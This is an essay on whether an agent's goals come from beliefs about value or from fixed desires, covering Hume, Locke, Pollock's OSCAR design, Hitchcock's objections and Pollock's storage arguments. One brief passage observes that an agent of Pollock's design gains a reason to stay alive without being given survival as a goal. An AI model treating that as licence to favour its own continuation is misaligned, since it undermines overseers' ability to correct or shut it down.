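# Do goals come from beliefs about what situations are worth, or from fixed desires?

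## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

An agent that makes plans needs goals, and philosophers have long disagreed about what in the agent supplies them. On one view, an agent works out its goals from beliefs about how good various situations would be. On the other, goals come from desires that reasoning about what is good does not produce or remove. The question belongs to the philosophy of mind and to ethics, but economists also face a version of it, as does anyone who must decide what to build into an artificial agent.

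Suppose a woman who has never left her own country is deciding whether to take up foreign travel. John Pollock, a philosopher who also programmed an artificial reasoner called OSCAR, uses a similar example in *Evaluative Cognition*. If she decides in favour, travel becomes one of her goals, and she will save money and give up other things for it. She may have adopted this goal because she thought about the sights, the food and the people and judged that she would enjoy them. Or she may have longed to be elsewhere since childhood, never asked whether she would enjoy it, and used her reading only to choose a destination. Her preparations might look the same either way.

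### Situations, goals and desires

A situation token is one way the world might be, with every detail settled, down to a traveller's seat number on the plane. A situation type is a partial description that many tokens fit. "Travelling abroad" is a type that covers both tokens in which the traveller falls in love with Lisbon and tokens in which she loses her passport there. A goal is a situation type that an agent sets out to bring about and makes plans for. Goals have to be types because nobody can describe a whole world, let alone aim at one. Pollock adds that the agent must believe the world will not, or may not, come to fit the type unless the agent steps in. People can value the sunrise, for example, but they don't make it a goal because they expect it to happen without them.

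A value belief is a belief about how good, or how well liked, situations of some type can be expected to be. It is about what to expect because a type can include both good and bad situations. Like any belief, it represents the world as being a certain way, and it can be wrong.

"Desire" is the hardest term to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) sorts theories of desire by what they take to be essential to it. On the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about, so a person who desires tea is disposed to make some. A rival theory identifies desire with a disposition to take pleasure in seeming to have the thing. Another, which may go back to Socrates, identifies it with the belief that the thing is good. That last definition would settle the question in advance, since every desire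 would be a belief about value. It also fits animals badly, because rats seem to desire to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good. It is therefore more useful to define a desire as a state that disposes an agent to pursue something, whether or not the agent believes it to be good.

PhilPapers' *desire and motivation* points out that philosophers often use "desire" as a technical term for any state that motivates. In that usage, "all motivation requires desire" is true but nearly uninformative. If a belief about her future enjoyment moved the woman to travel, she counts as desiring to travel simply because something moved her. The disagreement is over whether the belief or the desire came first.

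Pollock describes goal adoption as part of a cycle in which an agent forms beliefs about the world, evaluates the world as it believes it to be, makes plans to improve it, and acts. Its actions change the world, it forms new beliefs, and the cycle repeats. He divides the practical side of this cycle into five jobs: evaluating the world, adopting goals, constructing plans, adopting plans and executing them. Researchers in artificial intelligence have written a great deal about constructing and executing plans. Pollock observes that they have generally assumed the agent can attach values to states of affairs, and have said little about where those values come from. The dispute about the traveller is whether, in the step from evaluating the world to adopting a goal, her evaluation produces the goal or merely serves a desire she already had.

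### Hume's thesis and the two directions of fit

In Aristotle's account of deliberation, as David Hitchcock describes it in *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), a person starts with a wish for some end and works backwards through the means to something they can do now. The wish comes first, and beliefs supply the means. David Hume argued for this order in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), where he wrote, "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions." Hume's "passions" include desires as well as emotions such as fear and anger.

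Hume argued by elimination. Mathematical reasoning relates ideas to one another, and it affects action only by informing judgments about causes and effects, as when a merchant adds up his accounts to learn what sum will pay his debts. A person learns what leads to what by reasoning about causes and effects, but this knowledge does not move someone who is indifferent to both the cause and the effect. The impulse to act must therefore come from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning directs it from the end towards the means. Hume added that a passion such as anger or thirst, unlike a belief, does not represent anything, so it cannot conflict with the truth. The Humean view, in the form that matters for the traveller, is that beliefs alone never motivate, and that reasoning produces a new desire only from an existing one.

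On Hume's view, beliefs can still change many desires. Hume wrote that he may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but that the longing ceases once he is convinced it is not. His view likewise allows that a traveller can lose her wish to go abroad when she hears about the food. Both sides therefore expect many desires to change when beliefs change, so a desire that disappears along with a mistaken belief is not by itself evidence against Hume.

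Hume's successors often put his contrast in terms of "direction of fit", meaning that beliefs are supposed to fit the world, while desires are supposed to make the world fit them. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, retell Elizabeth Anscombe's standard illustration, in which a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and records what he buys. The list is like a desire, and the record is like a belief. If the purchases don't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

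The philosopher Michael Smith tried to replace the metaphor with a description of how beliefs and desires work. When a person perceives that something is not the case, a belief that it is the case tends to disappear, whereas a desire that it be the case tends to endure and disposes the person to bring it about. If the traveller believed she was in Lisbon, she would stop believing it once she looked around her own kitchen. She would still want to be in Lisbon, and that desire would dispose her to buy a ticket.

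Sobel and Copp doubt that direction of fit distinguishes beliefs from desires. An experienced driver on a hot road sees what looks like a puddle but still believes the road is dry, because she takes the appearance for an illusion. Smith could require that the perceiver believe the perception to be accurate, but then he would be explaining belief in terms of belief. Some desires don't fit the definition either. Sobel and Copp describe a fair-weather football fan who really does want her team to win, but stops wanting it when the team starts losing. These cases seriously weaken direction of fit as a definition, but it still works as a rough description of how beliefs and desires usually differ.

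Some philosophers try to ground Hume's slogan on this contrast. The encyclopedia entry *Direction of Fit* (2013) describes their argument that being motivated means trying to change the world, while beliefs are supposed to match it, so no belief about what is best or right could ever be enough to move anyone. The inference is too quick, because a single state could fit the world in one respect and change it in another. The traveller's belief that she would enjoy going abroad has to fit the facts about her enjoyment. If the belief moved her, she would be making a different proposition true, that she goes abroad. The same state could therefore respond to evidence about her enjoyment and also move her to go. Among the opponents of the Humean view, PhilPapers lists "besire" theorists, who hold that some states are belief and desire at once. We would have to find out whether people or other agents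 have such states, since a metaphor about shopping lists cannot settle it.

### Three positions

Humeans hold that goals come from desires alone. On their view, the woman wants to travel because she already wants something else, such as novelty or a break from her relatives, and believes that travel will provide it. If we trace her wants back far enough, we reach a desire that she did not reason her way to.

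An opponent can hold that goals come from value beliefs. On this view, a person forms a belief about how much she would like travelling, counting both the dull flights and the splendid evenings, and adopts the goal because the belief is favourable. She needs no earlier desire for travel or for anything it leads to. Pollock's theory is of this type, with value beliefs that concern expected liking.

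John Locke gave up a position close to this one. When he first published on the subject, he took it for granted that the greater good determines the will. In *An Essay, Book II, Chapter XXI*, he reconsidered and concluded that a good can be "apprehended and acknowledged" without moving a person to pursue it. A man convinced that plenty is better than poverty will not act on that belief as long as he is content with poverty. Locke thought that people are moved by a present uneasiness at the lack of something, and he counted that uneasiness as desire. His observation is hard to deny, and it is evidence against the claim that value beliefs always produce goals in human beings, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that an agent could work that way, or that a fully rational one would. In Pollock's model, by Hitchcock's account, a fully rational agent would come to desire a goal on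 judging it suitable and stop desiring it on judging it unsuitable, and Pollock conceded that people do neither reliably.

In the mixed position, goals come from desires, but a person can reject them because of beliefs about their value. Locke is an early source for this position too. He wrote that the mind can in most cases suspend a desire, examine its object "on all sides", and weigh it against others before acting. Pollock's model allows something similar. He used the term "optative disposition" for a quick, built-in or conditioned tendency to adopt a goal without reasoning about its value, such as the tendency to try to relieve hunger or escape pain. As Hitchcock explains, the agent adopts such goals by default, unless it reasons that they are unsuitable. On this view, the traveller sees a poster and longs to go, then works out what the trip would be like before deciding whether to pursue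 it.

Hume thought reason could not veto an action. He argued that only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and that a contrary impulse could produce an action if it were acting alone. So if reason could stop the will, it could also start it, and he thought he had shown that it cannot. The first premise is the weak point, because something may be able to block an action without being able to produce one, as a brake can stop a car but not drive it. An engineer could build an agent in which an unfavourable value belief blocks a goal while a favourable one has no effect. But Hume also held that people mistake certain calm desires for reason because they feel so little when these operate, and he counted among them a "general appetite to good, and aversion to evil". A Humean can therefore redescribe the veto as one desire checking another. This redescription is always available, which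 makes it hard to test by watching what people do.

### Three senses of "fixed"

People who call a desire "fixed" may mean that it was built in from the start, that reasoning cannot revise it, or that it stays the same over time. Hume's examples of instincts "originally implanted in our natures" include the love of life and kindness to children, and Pollock's example of something built in is a field mouse's fear of a hawk's shadow. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, a well-known economics paper by Stigler and Becker (1977), starts from the difference between the second and third meanings. Its title is the old maxim that there is no disputing about tastes. Economists usually took the maxim to mean that persuasion cannot change a taste, though the taste might still change capriciously. Stigler and Becker preferred to read it as a claim that tastes are much alike in everyone and, like the Rocky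 Mountains, stay the same from year to year.

Locke's drunkard has a craving that is fixed only in the sense that reasoning does not change it. He acquired it through habit rather than being born with it. It returns at his usual drinking hour, and in between he sincerely resolves to stop. He sees that he is losing his health and money, and admits that they are worth far more than the wine and the company, but he goes to the tavern anyway. A modern psychologist would call the craving conditioned. Further conditioning might weaken it, but his judgment of what is good for him has not.

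A desire can also be stable and entirely open to revision. The traveller may go on wanting to see the world for forty years because nobody in that time gives her a reason to doubt that she would enjoy it. The dispute between the Humean view and its rivals is about what reasoning can produce or revise, so evidence that a desire is innate or has lasted for decades bears on it only indirectly.

Changes in behaviour can also mislead us about whether tastes have changed. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it. Stigler and Becker explain this with a constant taste. In their account, the listener has built up a skill, so an hour of music now yields more appreciation than it used to. If Stigler and Becker are right, what a person pursues can change while the underlying taste stays the same.

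### The source of goals and the source of value

In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man answers that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he replies that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. Reasons have to stop somewhere, and Hume concluded that reason can never account for the ultimate ends of action.

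Most opponents of the Humean view could accept much of this argument. It makes a strong case that value has to start from something the agent did not reason its way to, but it does not follow that goals start there. Hume assumed that the starting point is itself an end, something a person pursues or avoids. But an agent might start with only likes, which are feelings of being more or less satisfied with its situation and contain no goals. Such an agent would have to learn from experience which types of situation it tends to like. It would form value beliefs on that basis and take all its goals from them, even though it had not reasoned its way to any of its likes.

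An agent's goals can therefore have a different source from what is valuable to it, and Hume and Pollock disagree mostly about what is fixed. For a Humean, desires are fixed, and beliefs add further goals as means to satisfying them. If goals instead come from beliefs about value, reasoning does not supply the agent's likes, but any goal based on them may change when the agent learns something. A designer who builds a Humean agent writes in its basic goals and knows what they are, while a designer who builds the other kind writes in likes and leaves the agent to discover what to pursue. Pollock admitted that how to get such an agent to serve a particular purpose was an open question.

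## Pollock's design for deriving goals from expected liking

Pollock reached his view by asking how one would build a rational agent. In *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993), he specified an agent that has beliefs about its surroundings, likes or dislikes its situation, and tries to change what it does not like. He then looked for the problems a designer would meet in building it, and argued that much of what we call rationality consists of the only apparent solutions to them. He called this reasoning from "the design stance". He developed the idea in *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) and gave a fuller theory of values in *Evaluative Cognition* (2001). In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he asked what an agent should do given its actual cognitive limits, rather than what an ideal agent would do.

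Pollock mainly claimed that one could build an agent that takes its goals from expected liking. He also claimed that it is hard to see how else to build an agent for unrestricted environments. Only the second claim would show that such an agent's goals have to come from value beliefs. It is less secure than the first, because showing that no other design would work is harder than showing that one would, and depends on how thoroughly the designer has looked for alternatives.

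### Liking and likability

The design starts with situation-liking, the degree to which an agent likes its present situation. Pollock concluded that this is a feeling that varies in strength over time and need not be about anything, like being cheerful about nothing in particular. A man in a dentist's chair likes his situation less than he will tomorrow, though tomorrow he will still remember the dentist and believe that he lives in the same world with the same history. The object of his liking therefore can't be the world as a whole. It can't be the present instant either, because what people expect to happen next week can cheer or worry them now.

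A designer can give a feeling to an agent that does not yet know anything, because feelings require no concepts. The agent could not have an attitude towards democracy until it had the concept of democracy.

Pollock noticed that his theory resembled Jeremy Bentham's view that only happiness is valuable in itself. But Pollock wanted to explain how agents evaluate things, and left open what is really valuable. He also meant something broader than happiness, a conglomerate of all the positive feelings people have. Hitchcock counts this breadth as an advantage. John Stuart Mill said he would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a pig satisfied, and Pollock's kind of agent can agree if it would like being Socrates more. This reading is a little strained because Pollock also called situation-liking a feeling of satisfaction, so Socrates would have to be dissatisfied in some respects but satisfied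 on the whole.

How much an agent likes its situation depends partly on what it believes, and its beliefs may be false. Pollock considered Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that can make the world seem any way its user chooses, without the user knowing that the machine is running. He imagined wanting to construct a unified field theory in physics but lacking the ability. Inside the machine, he would believe he had succeeded and be content. He thought this gave him no reason to get in, because he wanted to construct the theory, not just to think he had.

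He therefore judged situations by their likability, meaning how much the agent would like its situation if its relevant beliefs were true and complete. An agent can't determine this directly because it doesn't know which of its beliefs are false. It treats its present liking as a defeasible reason to value the situation, meaning a reason that holds unless something defeats it. If the agent discovers that a mistaken belief affected its liking, it substitutes an estimate of how much it would have liked the situation had it known the truth. A more comprehensive correction takes precedence over a less comprehensive one.

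Without such a correction, an agent could succeed by deceiving itself. Pollock pointed out in *OSCAR*, a description of his agent program, that an agent able to believe whatever it wanted could simply believe it had achieved its goals and do nothing.

The experience machine is an awkward example for Pollock, though. He rejected the machine because of something he wanted, and a Humean will say that this desire explains the verdict. Pollock can reply that he would dislike being in the machine if he knew he was there, so the verdict still depends on a feeling, but one he would have if he were better informed. Some pleasures also depend on ignorance. A woman halfway through a detective novel doesn't know who the murderer is, and finding out would spoil her evening. Taken literally, the definition of likability would rate her evening by how much she would enjoy it if she knew the ending. Pollock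 needs to limit which beliefs count as relevant, which the word "relevant" alone doesn't do.

### Learning what causes liking

An agent that only registered how much it liked its present situation would have no basis for choosing anything, so it also has to learn which types of situation raise or lower its liking. Pollock treated this as ordinary causal learning, like a child discovering that putting a finger in a candle flame hurts. The agent stores the results as values attached to situation types. He suggested that in people these stored values are feature-likings, which are standing attitudes such as a liking for Greek food. He thought a feature-liking was not a belief, but was open to the same criticism as the belief that situations of that type tend to make the agent like its situation.

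Liking can change from minute to minute, while most things worth doing take longer. A hike might bring an hour of sore legs before a splendid view. Pollock therefore treated liking as the rate at which an agent gains value, much as speed is the rate at which a car covers distance. To find the value of a whole course of events, which he called a scenario, one adds up the liking over time:

scenario-value(S) = ∫ situation-liking-at(t) dt, from t₀ to t₁

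Here t₀ is when the agent acts, and t₁ is when it stops functioning. Pollock found no natural cutoff before the end of the agent's life, and no reason to discount later feelings except the chance that the agent won't live to have them. An agent that expects to like its life on balance therefore has a reason to stay alive, even if its designer never gave it survival as a goal. This assumes that the scale has a real zero between liking and disliking.

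No agent can work out its whole future in detail. But to make a choice it only needs to know how its options differ. When people consider making a sandwich, in Pollock's example, they imagine the slight effort of going to the kitchen and preparing it, then the pleasure of eating it and the relief of their hunger. They ignore everything else, on the assumption that the sandwich will make no difference to it. What the agent stores for each type of situation is therefore the difference that the type makes:

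EV(S) = EXP(value-caused-by(S) / S occurs)

In this formula, S describes a type of situation, and the slash means "given that". The value caused by S is the change in liking that S brings about, added up over time. EXP is the mathematical expectation, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. If only a few values are possible, the agent can multiply each by its probability and add the products. These sums require a cardinal measure of liking. Pollock thought people have one as a rough sense of quantity rather than as numbers.

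The liking a situation causes can differ from the liking that accompanies it. Suppose a woman's best days are the ones when she goes walking, but she only walks when the sun is out. Some of her liking on those days comes from the sunshine, which she would have enjoyed without the walk. To find the value of walking itself, she has to consider how she would feel walking on a grey day and staying home on a sunny one. Her estimate is a conclusion about causes, so it can be wrong even if she is never wrong about how she feels at the moment.

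### A party and a walk

Suppose a man with a free evening can either go to a party or take a walk. When he goes to a good party, his liking is 2.5 units higher than it would otherwise have been for four hours, which comes to +10. A bad party lowers it by 1 unit for four hours, which comes to −4. Three in ten of the parties he has been to were good. The expected value of the party is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−4) = 3 − 2.8 = 0.2

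A walk reliably raises his liking by 2 units for two hours, so its value is 4.

When the invitation arrives, he feels a strong urge to go, which suggests the party as a goal. In Pollock's theory, anything with positive value can be a candidate goal, so the party would just about qualify if the man had nothing else to do. But he would otherwise take the walk, and the party is worth 3.8 units less, so he should follow his belief about their values rather than the urge. The strength of the urge doesn't enter the calculation, although he could treat it as evidence if his urges had reliably predicted what he would enjoy. The walk becomes a goal, and not just something he looks forward to, because it won't happen unless he acts.

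New information can reverse the decision. The party has a higher expected value than the walk if the probability that it will be good is above 4/7, or about 0.57. If the man learns that two close friends are coming, and seven in ten of the parties he has been to with them were good, the expected value rises to 7 − 1.2 = 5.8, and he should go. He might instead learn that he enjoyed one of his three good parties only because he didn't realise that the hosts were laughing at him. Had he known, he would have disliked it as much as the bad ones. With this correction, only two parties in ten count as good, and the expected value of a party falls to 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, so he should stay away from parties even if he has nothing better to do.

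Adopting a goal does not commit an agent to any particular plan, because plans have side effects and interfere with one another. Pollock's example is someone who plans to visit a friend in the afternoon and then needs to run an important errand. There is time for both, but the visit would be too rushed to enjoy. The best response is to add the errand and drop the visit in a single change. He therefore thought an agent should compare changes to its whole set of plans rather than evaluate plans one at a time.

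Pollock argued that an agent that evaluates plans by all their effects still needs goals to guide its search, because there are far too many possible plans to consider at random. A plan that is likely to achieve a valued goal is worth adopting unless its drawbacks turn out to be too great. When the agent stops believing that a goal is valuable, it no longer has a reason to search for ways to achieve it.

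### The argument from learned concepts

Pollock argued that a designer could not skip this learning by writing a list of values into a sophisticated agent in an unrestricted environment, though he thought this could work for a simple agent in a narrow one. To value democracy, for example, an agent must be able to represent it, and it probably can't have that concept without knowing a great deal about the world. Pollock suspected that even the concepts "mother" and "father" would not be much simpler.

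Building the necessary knowledge into the agent would take an enormous amount of work, and Pollock pointed to the difficulties of Cyc, a project that was trying to construct such a model of the world. The resulting agent would also fail in any world that differed from its built-in model. He concluded that a general-purpose agent has to learn most of its concepts, and it can't have values for concepts it hasn't learned yet.

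The agent must therefore add values as it learns. It can't add them at random, so they must depend on what it discovers about how the world works. Pollock inferred that the agent needs a kind of reasoning that produces new values. This reasoning could start from facts about what is objectively good if the agent could discover them, but he knew of no plausible account of how it could. Feelings of liking are available from the beginning, so he chose them as the starting point. Pollock seems to have changed his mind here. By Hitchcock's account, he had accepted in *Cognitive Carpentry* that a rational agent could take likings for types of situation as fundamental.

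The argument makes a good case that a general-purpose agent can't begin life with a value for democracy. It does not show that the agent has to infer the value later, because a systematic process need not be reasoning. Jones, Olson and Fazio explain in *Evaluative Conditioning* (2010) that people can form or change an attitude towards something merely because it appears with things they already like or dislike. A boy who hears about democracy only from an aunt he adores might come to value it this way, without any belief about what living in a democracy is like. Jones and his co-authors suspect that several processes produce such changes, so some may involve more thought than others.

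An agent can also acquire values without reasoning about expected liking. A duckling will follow the first large moving thing it sees after hatching. Its inborn rule lets experience determine what it follows, so it doesn't need an inborn concept of its mother. A child may adopt a parent's values out of trust. A designer could even wait until an agent had learned the concept of democracy and then write in a value for it by hand.

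Pollock himself relied on conditioning at an earlier stage of the process. He held that an agent's situation-liking at first responds mainly to states such as hunger, thirst, fatigue and pain, which involve no concepts. Later it also responds to beliefs, as when a woman hears that a coup has ended democracy in her country and likes her situation less. Pollock thought that only conditioning could give beliefs this effect, because the original bodily responses contain no concepts for the agent to reason from. He admitted that conditioning is crude and that a long chain of causes must connect an abstract concept such as democracy to bodily feelings. But if conditioning can make a belief about democracy change how an agent feels, it could presumably also make the agent pursue democracy directly, so the argument from concepts doesn't rule out such an agent.

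Inference adds the ability to correct a value. Suppose the boy realises that he only ever enjoyed his aunt's company, not democracy. If he valued democracy because he believed it caused his enjoyment, he now has a reason to reconsider, but if mere association produced the attitude, it may survive the discovery. The best case for value beliefs is therefore that they let an agent fix mistakes it would otherwise keep. This is a good reason to build an agent Pollock's way, but it doesn't show that his way is the only one.

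Some psychologists also dispute how much an agent has to learn. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, appeal to constraints on what can be learned and hold that our motives and concepts evolved to be intertwined. They begin with Charles Darwin's note "read monkeys for preexistence", a comment on Plato's claim that our "necessary ideas" come from the soul's existence before birth.

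Pollock accepted some innate concepts too. He thought evolution could not easily build in a fear of hawks but could build in a fear of certain shapes. He also thought an agent might have innate concepts of itself and of other agents like itself, since its own structure stays the same in any environment. These might explain people's natural responses to property, revenge and moral matters. This is a large concession, because a mother is also an agent like oneself. The argument is much stronger for concepts such as democracy and foreign travel, which our distant ancestors had no use for.

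### Why the agent still needs urges

In *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter describing OSCAR, Pollock explains that any realistic agent must be able to function before it has the general knowledge it needs to judge whether its goals are suitable. An infant that waited to establish by induction that food relieves hunger would starve. He therefore gave the agent optative dispositions, which are unreasoned tendencies to adopt goals such as relieving hunger.

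Optative dispositions are among what Pollock called "quick and inflexible" modules. Someone catching a baseball uses such a module to predict the ball's path, because calculating the parabola would take too long. The module is fast partly because it doesn't account for obstacles, so its prediction fails if the ball hits a tree. A disposition to eat when hungry is useful for similar reasons, and it can likewise go wrong if the food is spoiled.

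In people, optative dispositions produce desires. According to *The Theoretical Basis*, if an ideally rational agent believes that a thing's expected likability is too low, that belief should override its desire for the thing.

Pollock thought that even with these dispositions, an artificial agent would at first need protection and teaching, as a child does, because it could not learn enough about causes quickly enough to look after itself in a hostile environment.

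Such an agent's goals would change a great deal as it learned. At first it would have few value beliefs, so most of its goals would come from urges it had never evaluated, much as Hume's theory would predict. With more experience, it could reject more of these goals and propose others that didn't come from urges. Two agents with the same built-in dispositions could therefore end up with very different goals.

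### How OSCAR chooses goals

OSCAR's central component is a reasoner that draws provisional conclusions and retracts them when it finds good reasons against them. An agent needs to treat its plans the same way, because it may discover that a plan rests on a false belief, or find a better plan. Pollock did not want to build a second reasoner for plans, so in the design he describes in *The Theoretical Basis*, the agent turns practical questions into questions about what to believe. It adopts a plan by forming the belief that the plan is "adoptable", which it can defend or retract like any other belief. Pollock called this "doxastification", from the Greek word for belief.

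Goals enter by the same route. OSCAR has a permanent interest in finding suitable goals. When it concludes that a goal is suitable, a stored instruction tells it to look for adoptable plans that would achieve the goal. When it finds one, it checks whether the conditions for the plan's steps hold. If they do, it sends the action to a module that starts carrying it out. The man with the free evening would come to believe that a walk is a suitable goal, plan a route, check that it is still light, and set off. If OSCAR can't answer one of these questions by thinking, it can adopt the goal of finding out. To learn the time, for example, it has to look at a clock.

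This part of the design is weaker evidence against Hume than it may appear. Pollock describes the judgment that a plan is adoptable as a belief "in name only". No fact makes it true, and its only purpose is to let one reasoner do two jobs. A Humean could run an agent's desires through the same machinery. The belief about expected likability differs because it concerns how much the agent would like a type of situation, and experience can show it to be false.

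The agent forms a goal from that belief without inferring a further fact. Hitchcock lists three such steps in Pollock's model: from beliefs about expected liking to desires, from beliefs about the relative value of plans to intentions, and from the agent's strongest present desire to an action. Pollock held that we can criticise all three as rational or irrational, explicitly disagreeing with Hume.

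Pollock never finished building the parts of OSCAR that matter most here. *The Theoretical Basis* describes the reasoning system as fully implemented and the practical system on top of it as "not yet fully implemented". The program had an interface for quick and inflexible modules but did not yet contain any. If those modules include optative dispositions, OSCAR had no urges to overrule. In a short paper also called *OSCAR*, Pollock (2007) described the architecture as fully implemented, although he was still designing the planner that would take account of values and probabilities. Both could be true because, according to the longer *OSCAR* paper, the architecture was only "the skeleton of an agent", and a complete agent would also need sensors, a means of acting on the world and more rules of inference. Pollock had also not yet implemented the agent's ability to think about and redirect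 its own thinking.

Pollock did build a simpler planner, which he called "not particularly impressive". In one of his demonstrations, OSCAR starts in a library and has to find out the time. It reasons backwards from knowing the time to reading a clock, and from there to walking to the clock. But Pollock gave it the goal as part of the problem. In a separate comparison on 212 logic problems, OSCAR's reasoner was on average 40 times faster than a leading program called Otter and solved 16 problems that Otter could not. Otter solved 3 that OSCAR's reasoner could not. These results are good evidence that the reasoner worked, but they don't show where goals come from.

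Hitchcock wrote that Pollock had implemented his model of practical reasoning in OSCAR, but Pollock himself claimed less. Neither of the two *OSCAR* papers reports a run in which the program disliked its situation, learned what would improve it and adopted a goal as a result. Pollock never had a working agent on which to test his theory of goals, so the case for it rests on his arguments.

### Hitchcock's objections

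Hitchcock thought Pollock's model was better than models that use only beliefs and desires, but he argued that it was incomplete. He called it solipsistic because it makes no provision for agents to talk to one another, let alone discuss what to do. Pollock's later work answers part of this objection. In one of his examples, an object looks red to him, but a reliable colleague tells him that it isn't, and he treats the colleague's statement as evidence. If a friend told an agent that it would enjoy walking, the agent could treat that as evidence too. But this covers only learning from what others say, which is a small part of deciding together how to spend an evening. Two people doing that also make proposals and respond to each other's objections.

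Hitchcock also called the model egoistic, because everything the agent does serves to make the world more to its own liking. He didn't mean that the agent cares only about itself. Most parents like their situation better when their baby is healthy, quite apart from their own convenience. But if a parent doesn't care whether the baby is healthy, Pollock's theory gives no rational grounds for criticizing that indifference. "Morally speaking," Hitchcock wrote, "Pollock's 'rational agent' is a monster."

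Pollock could reply that likability rules out some kinds of callousness. If a father would be distressed to learn that his baby was sick, he can't make his situation more likable by avoiding the news. A designer could also build in sympathy, so that other people's suffering lowered the agent's situation-liking. But neither reply applies to a father who knows all the facts and feels nothing. Hitchcock is right that the theory gives no grounds for criticizing him. Pollock can fairly say that he was explaining how agents evaluate their situations, and that one can accept his account of where goals come from while using a different theory to judge which goals are wrong.

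Hitchcock complains that Pollock's model is unsocial because its agent can't belong to a group that makes decisions together, such as a family, an academic department or a company. The agent could presumably treat a department's decision as a fact and plan around it. The harder problem is that departments also adopt goals, yet a department has no feeling of liking its situation. Pollock's theory would need a rule for whose feelings count and how to combine them, unless groups get their goals in some other way. If they do, expected liking is at most one source of goals among planning agents.

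Hitchcock also questioned what should happen to a desire when an agent decides not to act on it. Pollock held that a rational agent does whatever it most wants to do at the time. This only gives sensible results if the strength of each desire matches the value of satisfying it, and the strength of built-in desires often doesn't. Hitchcock gave the example of people who must ration food or water to survive. They may have a fierce desire to eat or drink what is in front of them, and only a weak desire to wait. Pollock seems to have assumed that a fully rational agent would reason the fierce desire away. Hitchcock thought it would be just as rational to keep the desire and override it.

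The man with the party invitation faces the same problem. If he acts on his strongest desire, and his urge to go to the party does not weaken, he will go even though he believes the walk would be better. A designer could solve this by having the value belief weaken the urge, or by leaving the urge alone and having the belief determine whether he acts on it. Pollock says the belief should "override" the desire, which is compatible with both solutions.

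A good practical argument supports Hitchcock's solution. A woman rationing water will need her thirst again when rescuers arrive, and if she had reasoned it away, she would have to restore it by more reasoning. But until they arrive, she must keep overriding her thirst, and a single lapse could use up the water.

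## The cost of storing values, preferences and reflexes

Whether an agent overrides an urge or reasons it away, it needs access to its values when it chooses. Pollock argued that limited memory and time restrict the form in which an agent can store them. His argument relies on some very large numbers, several of which are wrong.

### Why have goals at all?

An agent could in principle do without goals. Markov decision planners, a family of programs in artificial intelligence, start with a set of possible states of the world, a value for each state, and the probabilities that each action will turn one state into another. They search for a policy, which prescribes the best action in every state. Because these programs put values on whole states, they never have to choose some part of the world as a goal.

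Pollock objected that the real world has too many states. He took the universe to contain about 10^78 elementary particles. If each could be in only 16 conditions, the number of states of the universe would have more digits than there are particles. Most differences between these states matter to nobody, so he tried a much cruder description that uses only the answers to 300 yes-or-no questions about the world. These still distinguish 2^300 states, or about 10^90, which is roughly a trillion times the number of particles, so no agent could store a separate instruction for each one.

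An agent therefore has to ignore most differences between states. Pollock's solution was to pick out parts of the world that the agent can change and that tend to affect how good the whole is. Changing them in ways that tend to improve the whole becomes a goal, though the value of a goal can depend on how the agent reaches it. In Pollock's example, someone wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers him one if he eats a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle would achieve the goal, but ice cream is worth much less straight after a pickle.

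There are too many states for a policy to list them all, but a policy can also be a rule. "Take an umbrella if it is raining" covers every rainy state without mentioning the other 299 questions. Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, notes that a learning program's policy may be a lookup table or a function. With a good enough function, an agent could act sensibly in states it had never met, without representing any goal. Pollock's figure of 10^90 therefore shows that agents have to simplify, and goals are one way to do it. An agent can also combine goals with new information. A traveller trying to reach the station will look for another route when she hears that the bridge is closed, whereas a rule that sends her over the bridge is useless until somebody changes it.

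### Ranking every combination

An agent with goals and candidate plans needs values to compare them. Economists usually start from preferences, because people can't read numbers off their feelings but can often tell which of two things they would rather have. Consistent preferences rank things from best to worst. This ranking is only ordinal, like the finishing order of a race, which shows who came first but not by how much. On a cardinal scale, differences and sums also have meaning, as they do for the runners' times.

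Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage independently proved that a ranking can determine a cardinal measure of value if it includes gambles and satisfies certain axioms. Suppose a man prefers a concert to a film and a film to staying in. He would be equally happy with the film for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of the concert and a 40% chance of staying in. If staying in counts as 0 and the concert as 10, the film must count as 6. The 0 and the 10 are arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but once we choose them, his preferences fix the other numbers.

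Pollock did not dispute this theorem, but he asked whether an agent could store only a preference ranking and compute numerical values from it. In *Thinking about Acting*, he describes basing values on preferences as "computationally impossible".

His argument uses the same 300 questions. Each has two answers, so there are 600 simple situation types and 2^600 ways to combine them. No agent could rank them all. Even if the agent cared about only 30 of the simple types and left out every combination to which it was indifferent, the ranking would barely shrink, because a combination of something valuable and something neutral is still valuable. For example, eating ice cream while a traffic light somewhere is red is as good as eating ice cream. The agent could leave out only the combinations that contain none of the 30.

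Pollock miscounted the neutral combinations. Taking 30 types from 600 leaves 570, so there are 2^570 neutral combinations, not the 2^540 he printed. The agent can therefore omit about one combination in a billion, which is far more than Pollock allowed but still saves almost no storage.

The agent can save much more space by assuming that neutral things make no difference unless the ranking contains an entry to the contrary. Then it has to rank only the combinations of the 30 types it cares about. There are 2^30 of these, or about 1.07 billion. Pollock put the number at 2^60, which he gave as roughly 8 × 10^19 (it is about 1.2 × 10^18), and concluded that the ranking would exceed the capacity of the human brain by many orders of magnitude. He may have confused 30 types with 30 questions that have two answers each, which would give 60 types.

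This mistake matters because, with 30 types, Pollock has not shown that an artificial agent couldn't work from a ranking. Recording the order of 2^30 items takes about 30 billion bits, which a computer could store in about four gigabytes. Pollock relied on Thomas Landauer's estimate, published in 1986, that the brain's capacity is about 10^9 bits. If Landauer was right, the ranking would be about 30 times too big for a person.

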